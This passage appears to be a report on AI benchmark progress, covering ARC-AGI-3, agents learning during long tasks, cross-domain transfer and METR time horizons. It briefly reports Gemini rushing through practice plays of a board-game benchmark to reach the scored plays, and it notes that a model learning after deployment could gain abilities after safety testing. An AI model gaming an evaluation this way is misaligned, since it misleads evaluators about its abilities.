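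Results for other models fit this explanation but don't prove it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and scored 83.9% and 81.7%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Skill with the static grids of the first two tests evidently doesn't ensure skill at the exploration the third requires. Sonnet may have had relevant practice that Inkling lacked, or it may be better at long tasks in general. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores may also come from different harnesses.

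Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none". That run cost more than the one at high effort, so the model was probably still doing a lot of reasoning in its visible notes and replies. The score is therefore only weak evidence that the games were familiar to it.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Much of its progress on the older format therefore did not carry over to the newer one, even allowing for the harness. But AI has passed 85% sooner on each new version, taking five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Companies may have become faster at preparing models for a new test, or the models may need less preparation.

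The most likely explanation is a mixture of real improvement and practice on similar games. Astra can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from very little play, which no model could do in March, and better memory lets it use what it learns. How much it practiced matters for predicting how it would handle a different kind of task. A good test would be to give the same model a benchmark in a new format before anyone could train for it.

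### The cost compared with people

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished. At the 42% completion rate for the public games, people cost roughly $35 per finished game, about a tenth of Astra's cost. The private games are harder, so the true human cost is probably somewhat higher.

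These costs cover different things. Most of the payment to people was for their time and willingness to come in. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. An employer has to pay for the person's time, so the $35 is more useful for judging whether AI could replace human work.

The gap may also close soon. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance generally falls at least ninefold a year. If the price of Astra's performance fell ninefold, a game would cost about $38 after a year.

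Reducing a model's reasoning doesn't always save money. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with maximum reasoning, and 35.2% at a cost of $49,791 with reasoning set to none. A model that reasons less before each move probably makes more moves, and each one adds the cost of processing the game again.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. ARC Prize had said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

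Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They have a fixed format, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Much real work has none of these features. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra lost more than a third of the points. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

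Even without the label, the result is important by ARC Prize's own standards. Before the scores rose sharply, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI.

Chollet had expected a frontier model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. After Astra did so in about six months, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that its speed would surprise many people, according to the same Hacker News discussion. He gave no date for AGI in those remarks.

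## Do systems learn from experience while they work?

Agents can improve during a long job even though their weights stay the same, because they can keep notes, files and code. How much they improve varies widely by task. In tests published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept raising their scores over 12 hours of mostly technical work but got no better at an obscure board game over 30 attempts. By October, newer models were also improving at the board game with practice.

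### What an agent can keep when its weights are fixed

If the weights don't change, anything an agent learns during a job has to be stored outside them. The most direct place to store it is the context, the text the model processes at each step: its instructions, its earlier output and the results of its commands. In-context learning lets the model use all of this. But a long job can fill the context many times over, so the harness compacts it from time to time, replacing older text with a summary.

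A summary can leave out something that matters later. OpenAI has therefore added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets GPT-6 Astra look in earlier messages for requirements and test results that its notes left out.

Agents can also write notes to files, which survive compaction. The testing company Vals AI had Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that an exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the model's best equipment. Astra later recorded that a tall green thing ahead was sugarcane, not a creeper. Yet it spent several hours after the loss doing little except growing potatoes, so useful notes about details did not guarantee a sensible plan.

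Code is another way to store what an agent has learned. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gives models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The agent runs practice games, sees how the program loses and rewrites it. The finished program can play without the model.

The harness controls which of these stores the model sees. For the card game Slay the Spire 2, a team from Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions dropped the running record. Their harness builds a fresh input for each decision from fixed instructions, the legal moves, relevant rules, summaries of past games and a library of tactical advice. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the agent won three of ten games without the stored material and six of ten with the library. With so few games, chance alone would give the library a lead this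 large about 18% of the time. The researchers supplied the advice, by hand or from templates, so this comparison tests whether the agent could use a memory, not whether it could build one. But agents that kept learning between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those without that memory stopped at levels 2 to 4.

### Changing the weights after deployment

Developers can also train a model further after releasing it. Usually they collect records of how people use it, fine-tune a new version and release that weeks or months later. Every user gets the improvement, but individual agents don't get better at their own jobs between releases.

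A less demanding method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each customer. Suppose one layer of a network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The developer trains two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the layer. The two thin grids contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the layer. Test-time training, which entrants in the ARC contests used, goes further and adapts the weights to a single puzzle.

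New training can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights, and new training adjusts those weights only to reduce the error on the new examples. Howard and Ruder had this problem with their language model.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the difficulty. Let its error on an old task be (w − 2)² and its error on a new task (w − 6)². Training on the new task alone moves w to 6, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 16. A developer can instead minimise

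(w − 6)² + λ(w − 2)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. If λ is 1, w settles at 4 and both errors are 4. If λ is 3, w settles at 3, and the errors are 1 on the old task and 9 on the new one. No value of λ gives zero error on both.

Real networks have billions of weights, so there is much more room to fit a new skill without disturbing an old one. Some methods estimate which weights matter most to earlier tasks and penalise changes to those. Replay methods mix old examples into the new training data, which requires keeping the old data. Developers can also avoid the conflict by putting each skill in a separate add-on that they can switch off, but then a skill in one add-on does little to help the system learn the next, so this falls short of continual learning.

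Weight updates also complicate safety testing. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a system that learns on the job could gain dangerous abilities after its developer finished testing it. Good notes could cause the same problem, but people can read and delete them. A change spread over billions of weights is hard to inspect.

Research on learning after deployment is growing, though much of it concerns models with fixed weights. CL-bench has 1,899 tasks on learning from material in the context. Continual Learning Bench tests improvement over sequences of tasks but has only six of them. One reason for the focus on fixed weights is that large reinforcement learning runs are expensive and usually cover few environments, while researchers can test learning from feedback in the context across many. The two largest sets of results from 2026,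 EdgeBench and EBR-bench, also hold the weights fixed, so they can't show whether a leading model would keep its skills through months of updates.

### Twelve hours with feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, tracks how agents' scores change over runs of at least 12 hours. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as fraud audits, 13 in formal mathematics and eight games. For the tasks where the researchers recorded how long human experts take, the average was 57 hours.

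The agent can get feedback by running unlimited tests of its work in its own workspace or by submitting the work to a separate judge. The judge scores it against hidden cases or criteria and may also return diagnostics. The software also scores the current work at fixed intervals without notifying the agent, so researchers can follow progress between submissions.

ByteDance ran five models three times on each task. Individual runs were uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth curve:

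S(t) = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores so far after t hours, Smax is the level that the curve approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β sets how abrupt the rise is. With invented values of 60 points for Smax and two hours for tmid, the curve gives these scores:

| Hours worked | Score if β is 1 | Score if β is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 |
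| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 |
| 10 | 50 | 57.7 |
| 22 | 55 | 59.5 |

If β is 1, the first 30 points take two hours and the next 25 take another 20 hours. Each doubling of the time doubles the ratio of points gained to points remaining, from 30:30 after two hours to 40:20 after four.

The paper derives the curve from a simple theory. A task's score consists of many small units, and each unit the agent solves makes related ones easier. If x is the share already solved, then

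rate of progress = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to improve. With β at 1, the rate is 0.09 when x is 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. The rate is per unit of logarithmic time, so progress depends on the factor by which the hours worked increase. According to the paper, this is because each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities an agent has to search.

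The fit is extremely close, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. But this supports the theory less than it seems to, because many S-shaped curves would fit well. A best score so far can never fall, and averaging 134 of them smooths out most irregularities. Three other curves tested in the paper fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the paper's own curve. The curve is more useful for prediction. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it forecast the average scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point. Someone running many agents could use it to decide whether to pay for a few more hours.

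### Learning, or just more attempts?

A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because repeated attempts will eventually produce a better result by chance. ByteDance therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, allowing 12 hours per task each time. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts averaged 36.1.

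Luck in repeated attempts can't fully explain the 6.9-point difference. But the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work. A programmer who had to delete all their code every two hours would get less done in a day, even if writing that code had taught them nothing. To separate the effects of knowledge and saved work, researchers could let the agent keep its notes but start with an empty workspace. The more of its lead over the restarts it kept, the more of the gain would be due to knowledge rather than saved work.

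One run in the paper shows how the gains came about. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the detectors' data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions, or 12%, raised it by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored parts of the analysis separately, and these scores showed that the main gap was in the speed and separation of the two black holes that produced the waves. The agent concentrated on that part between the fourth and fifth hours and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0. That part counted for 30% of the total, so the change added about 7.4 points.

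A larger context also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

ByteDance also reports that agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months. It chose 18 tasks on which models scored similarly on their first attempt (about 7 out of 100 on average) and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. This gain rose about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

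An eightfold rise is three doublings, so those two models imply a doubling every 74 days. Doubling every three months would have produced slightly more than a fivefold rise. The figures differ because the three-month estimate comes from a line through the two leading models at each date, while the eightfold figure compares only two models. According to ByteDance Seed's project page, the trend covers releases up to May.

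Ratios like this are unreliable when the starting figure is small. Suppose the measured gains were 3 points for the first model and 24 for the last. If the first model's true gain was 4, gains rose sixfold and doubled every 86 days. If it was 2, they rose 12-fold and doubled every 62 days. The trend also can't continue for long, because a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points. Gains could double slightly less than two more times from 24, which would take under six months at the claimed pace.

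A larger gain may also reflect better knowledge, because if two models both fail at first, the one that knows more physics will get more out of the judge's comments. The paper shows that later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just submitting more often.

On the full benchmark, most of the difference between models appeared within the first two hours. At that point, Opus 4.8 had scored 39.0 and China's GLM-5.1 had scored 26.0. Over the next ten hours, Opus gained 12.3 points and GLM gained 11.4. Newer models probably make better use of early feedback, but a two-hour gain on 18 tasks is a poor basis for predicting how fast agents will learn over weeks.

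### Thirty plays of a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether practice makes a model better when each attempt starts afresh. Agents repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and rewards planning and careful play. The section takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives, which the agent has to discover.

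In July, Epoch AI reported on agents that played a game with a rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their plays counted, so an agent with 30 plays could use 24 for practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over the 30 plays and stayed far below an expert's score of 20.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were bad at managing fatigue, the game's equivalent of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. The two models took 2.1 and got fewer than eight.

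They also explored very little. Before each play, the agent builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best decks may be able to score twice as much as the worst. The main choices in building a deck allow 32 broad types, but each model used one type for at least half of its practice plays, and in some cases for all of them. Gemini ended plays 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Better notes alone would not have fixed this. When Epoch AI gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the agents had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

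The test may have understated what the models could do. Generality Labs, which audited it in July, praised the game but criticised its memory setup. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and it proposed making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI refused, explaining in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* that keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. Memory settings also had mixed effects, as Opus 4.8 did slightly better on the game when the harness compacted its context sooner but had benefited from a longer context on EdgeBench.

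### One powerful card

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Epoch AI accepts that this strategy was legitimate, and the best of its human testers had used it too. Epoch AI still banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model could find one trick.

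Finding the trick still took some skill, since earlier models had played the card without making full use of it. But the perfect scores don't establish that Astra learned from practice. It could look up cards before its first game, so it might have found the trick without any practice.

Epoch AI has a better test of whether models learn from experience while they work. It gives a model either ten plays or only two, counts the better of the last two plays in both cases, and takes the difference as the gain from practice. In July the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI had found that in one setting Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two, a gain of nearly a quarter of the maximum, and other leading models completed two to three more. Results with 18 plays were hardly better than with ten, so Epoch AI stopped running the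 longer test.

The October results replace July's main finding for newer models. Leading models now score higher on average than the median human tester, and occasionally match the best. The comparison is based on only 13 people, with varying experience of the game, whom Epoch AI recruited through personal and professional contacts.

### Better play without a test of practice

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark shows equally fast progress in another card game, Slay the Spire, which models play by clicking on the screen. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that leading models went from barely beating it to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months. Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

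The game is almost ten years old and models have already learned a lot about it, so the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, while top players win about 95%. This shows that Astra's success doesn't come only from what it learned about the original game. But 35% is not an improvement on 17%, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's.

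These win rates show that models play long games better than they used to, but don't measure improvement from one game to the next. A model could win more often because it was better prepared before the first game.

Training a network's weights on one game can still produce much stronger play. According to Gigazine, a Japanese news site, a hobbyist trained a system on a home computer until it won 90% of games at the original game's hardest setting, including the fight with a hidden final boss. This took about a month and 13.8 million games, and few workplaces could offer an agent millions of attempts.

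### Why did the same models improve on one test and not the other?

EdgeBench and the July version of EBR-bench both included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so better models can't explain why their results disagree. An important difference is that on most EdgeBench tasks, the agent keeps improving the same piece of work and can return to its best version. In the board game, it has to play every round again, and only its knowledge can help. If this explains the disagreement, EdgeBench scores should fall sharply when agents keep their notes but lose their files.

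Feedback also differs. The agent working on gravitational waves got hundreds of scores in 12 hours, which showed where the main gap was. In Earthborne Rangers, the effects of a poor deck choice may not appear until many rounds later, when they are hard to tell apart from bad luck or bad tactics. If feedback is what matters, agents should improve at the game when they get a breakdown of where their fatigue came from, and EdgeBench's curves should flatten when the judge returns only a total. On a smaller scale, the hobbyist's system showed a similar pattern. It stopped learning when only wins counted, because it almost always lost, and recovered when its developer also rewarded progress through the game and remaining health.

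Familiarity with a kind of task could affect how well a model learns from experience, even when the feedback is the same. AI companies train their models heavily on code, mathematics and data analysis, which make up much of EdgeBench. Epoch AI took its July result as a sign that models remain limited by what they trained on. If so, practice on similar card games should help a model learn Earthborne Rangers faster, but its gains should shrink again on an unfamiliar kind of game. Astra's rapid success with ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that this limit is loosening, though its training may have included similar games.

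If the problem is too little exploration, requiring agents to try different decks should raise their scores without any new knowledge. Epoch AI has built a harness with up to four subordinate agents partly to test this, because models kept repeating the same strategies. In StarSkirmish, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents, which offers some support for the idea. But stronger models may practise more, so the practice may not have caused the higher scores. Too little exploration also can't be the whole problem, since earlier models had tried the powerful card and missed its potential.

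The change between July and October most likely came from newer models. If so, the gain from ten plays should keep growing with each generation, even with the card banned and no special training on the game. But part of the change may have come from the test itself, because in August Epoch AI told agents more clearly that they had to discover the objectives, which could have encouraged them to explore. Rerunning Opus 4.8 with the new instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

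## Do gains carry over to work that systems were not trained for?

Some gains carry over. Training a model on mathematics usually makes it better at programming too, but in experiments on small models it has done little for performance in law, medicine or finance, and has sometimes reduced it. Leading models still improve on most benchmarks at once, partly because companies train them for so many things. They do less well at work that only an expert can judge, or whose results take months to verify.

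### One factor behind many scores

A model's ECI score predicts most of its benchmark results well. To find out why, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The method treats each benchmark as a column of numbers, one per model. The first component is the weighted sum of these columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier components.

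If n benchmarks all have the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and the share is one twelfth, or 8%. If r is 0.5, the share rises to 54%.

Epoch AI found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive and fairly similar weight in it. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models, which may have made the common factor look a little stronger than it is.

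A simpler comparison supports a similar conclusion. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests from a set of 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, so a model's rank in programming is a good guide to its rank in quite different subjects.

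Psychologists have long found a similar factor in people's test results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Psychologists also usually compare people of one generation, while AI benchmarks compare models from different years. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

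### Why a shared factor doesn't prove transfer

Suppose a company runs one project to improve its models at algebra and another to improve them at contract law, and nothing learned in either project helps the other. The models score 20% on both subjects in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. The scores are perfectly correlated and one component explains all the variation, even though there has been no transfer between the subjects.

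Epoch AI calls this kind of world "contingent" and its opposite "deep". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The second component gives high weights to tests of operating a computer and doing office work with tools, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 and four other OpenAI models scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is only weak evidence for the contingent view, since the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

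Epoch AI thinks company spending may be better evidence of whether gains carry over. AI companies spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one underlying ability determined performance in all of them. But companies might buy these environments even if skills transferred well, because direct training is faster. Measuring transfer requires training a model in one field and testing it in another.

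### Training in one field, testing in another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, and knowledge-based subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in other fields.

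Individual models differ widely from these averages. DeepScaleR, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other fields. One 7-billion-weight coding model gained 30.12 points on code and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If the averages count every model equally, leaving out the coding model would reduce the gain in trained fields to about 1.3 points and the loss elsewhere to about 2.0. Models would still score lower outside their trained fields on average, but the size of that loss depends a good deal on this one model.

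The 18 models also differed in their training methods, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped somewhat with mathematics and code, but transferred poorly from one such subject to another. The pattern held when the researchers changed the training algorithm, trained for longer or started from a different model.

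*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training came from other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. The paper suggests that this is likely because pretraining has already given models deep knowledge of the first three fields, and reinforcement learning of almost any kind helps them use it. If so, much of what looks like transfer is a model making better use of what it already knew. Easy problems benefited most, which is consistent with this explanation.

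Other experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), training two models of 3 and 4 billion weights on mathematics preserved or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues, who also found that training on mathematics helps with code. Neither the reasoning nor the programming tests cover anything like legal or medical work.

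*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) tested an ability closer to adaptability, learning from feedback. The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns of conversation with a teacher who knew the answer, then gave them programming problems with a teacher who could see the results of some test cases. The models were no better than before on their first attempt, but they made better use of the teacher's comments afterwards. If this way of learning also carries over between fields further apart than mathematics and code, it could matter more than the transfer of any particular skill.

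All these models are small. The largest that Hu and colleagues tested has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3. Leading companies also train their models on many fields together rather than on one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* found that an even mixture of six fields improved reasoning in general, with little interference between the fields. The losses from narrow training are therefore probably weak evidence about leading models. The finding that skills transfer best between similar kinds of problem is more likely to hold for them.

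### Growth in different fields

METR's main time horizon comes almost entirely from software and research tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated horizons from published scores on nine other benchmarks. Many of these publish only an overall percentage, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It used the average rate from its own tasks, on which each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

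METR's assumption about how fast the odds of failure rise with task length can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people one minute, the other half take 16 minutes, and a model scores 90%. Its horizon is about 92 minutes under METR's assumption, but 36 minutes if each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 3.3. METR calls its individual results noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

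| Field | Time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use started much lower but grew at about the same rate. If models could do 100-minute software tasks and two-minute computer-use tasks, the 50-fold gap was between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of about two years, which is also METR's estimate.

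Poor mouse control explains part of the lag. OSWorld, which tests whether a model can control a computer by looking at the screen, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the underlying text of a web page, so inaccurate clicking was not the only problem. By late 2026 leading models could win most games of Slay the Spire at its easiest setting by clicking on the screen. Mouse control has therefore at least become a much smaller problem, though a card game is far simpler to operate than the dozen programs an office worker uses.

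Time horizons don't suit tests of video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, longer than any horizon for software tasks at the time. The number would mean little, since finding one fact in a long video takes no more steps of reasoning than finding it in a short one, and a person can skip through the video. METR therefore recommends reporting plain percentages for such tests.

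Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields. This is some evidence that progress is not confined to programming, but METR could only study fields that had benchmarks. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, and tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing. METR also had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up.

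### Physical work

The horizon for self-driving grew by far the slowest in METR's comparison, at 0.6 doublings a year. That is about 1.5-fold annual growth, compared with eightfold for a horizon that doubles every four months.

The natural measure for driving is the average time between failures. A 50% success rate is a reasonable way to compare coding agents, because a programmer can throw away a bad attempt, but it would be unacceptable for a car. Improving a car from one failure every 10 hours to one every 10,000 hours would take about ten doublings. That is nearly 17 years at Tesla's pace, or a little over three years at the pace of software horizons.

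Physical work is also slower to practise. If an attempt at loading a dishwasher takes five minutes, one robot needs about 35 days of continuous work to make 10,000 attempts, and someone has to put the dishes back each time. Developers can add robots or use simulations, but a simulation has to model details such as friction and soft materials accurately for the skill to carry over.

Driving is a poor guide to household robots because housework is harder in some ways and more forgiving in others. Roads have common rules and markings, while every kitchen is different and a robot has to grip objects without breaking them. But a dropped cup does less harm than a crash, so a robot could be useful in a home with a failure rate that would be intolerable on a road.

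### Judging arguments and designing tests

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings could both be true if the bar is lower than being useful to METR's staff, or if the findings cover different sets of designs.

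The grades reflect the opinions of a few specialists who design evaluations for a living. Their standard is demanding, since METR might learn nothing new from a competent design. The change over a year suggests real improvement, but two grades on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test from Redwood Research, since it had used LMCA in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). LMCA contains 560 short texts that each take a position on a subject such as decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments on seven qualities, including how strong and how central each one was. As Epoch AI explains, a model's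 score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

Experts disagree, so a score of 100 is not a realistic target. Four to six people independently rated a subset of about 50 arguments, and their level of agreement suggests a practical ceiling of about 85. The score rewards agreement with a small group of people, so a model would lose points for noticing a flaw they had all missed. It also ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every argument 20 points too high could still get a perfect correlation. Finally, the score doesn't measure the ability to think of a good objection, which is harder than judging one.

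How well agents do depends on more than whether a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users, although code is usually easier to test than monitoring.

### Why slow or vague feedback is a problem

Reinforcement learning needs a large number of scored attempts. A program that checks an answer in one second can score 10,000 attempts in under three hours. But it may take six months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Ten thousand such trials would take 5,000 years if run one after another, or six months if 10,000 research teams worked in parallel.

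Expert judgement is quicker than waiting for the outcome, but it takes a lot of experts' time. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, six people rated some or all of a shared set of 50 critiques, then spent about eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. The meetings alone took up to 48 person-hours, or nearly one per critique.

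Judges also make mistakes. Suppose a judge sorts answers into good and bad and is right with probability p. Random mistakes shrink the apparent difference between a better and a worse method by a factor of 2p − 1, so when about half the answers are good, detecting that difference takes roughly

1 ÷ (2p − 1)²

times as many attempts. A judge who is right 70% of the time needs about six times as many as a perfect one. More attempts don't help when the mistakes are systematic, though. If judges tend to prefer long and confident answers, training will produce long and confident answers.

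One way to avoid the cost is to train a model to imitate the experts and have it score another model's attempts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explores whether LMCA's ratings can improve models this way. The method could supply unlimited feedback on questions without a checkable answer, but the judge would pick up any taste the experts share, good or bad, and pass it on to the models it trains.

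### Does it matter if companies have to train for every gap?

Many gaps have closed quickly once companies had a reason to close them. Computer use improved, and ARC-AGI-3's games went from almost impossible to nearly solved. Models had learned nothing from repeated plays of Epoch AI's board game, but within months newer models did. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents companies from training models for every task. If companies keep finding the money, computing power and data to do this, users may not care whether a model was trained for a task or carried the ability over from other training.

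The same record can also be evidence against general ability. If each gap closes only after targeted training, how quickly it closes shows how well companies prepare models, and models will again do poorly on the next unfamiliar task. In that case, Epoch AI argues, companies must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and progress will stay broad only as long as investment keeps growing. Training models for work with little data might never be worth the expense.

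The disagreement is about how much models improve in fields they weren't trained for, and even a small improvement could be decisive. Suppose again that there are 1,000 kinds of intellectual task and that companies train models for 50 more each year. Suppose also that training for one task raises a model's score by 40 points on that task and by only 0.2 points on each of the others. After four years, companies will have trained for 200 tasks, and the model's score on each of the remaining 800 will have risen by 200 × 0.2, or 40 points. Direct training alone would have taken 20 years to cover all 1,000 tasks.

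Real transfer is much less even than this. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that transfer is strong between similar fields and close to zero, or negative, between distant ones. Tasks in a well-covered area such as engineering might then improve with almost no task-specific training, while isolated tasks might not improve until systems were trained on them directly.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests that leading models do badly on also attract more attention than tests they do well on, which makes transfer look rarer than it is. AI companies could run a cleaner experiment by leaving one profession, such as accountancy, out of a model's reinforcement learning and measuring how much the model improves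 at it anyway.

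## How far do gains on tests show up in real work?

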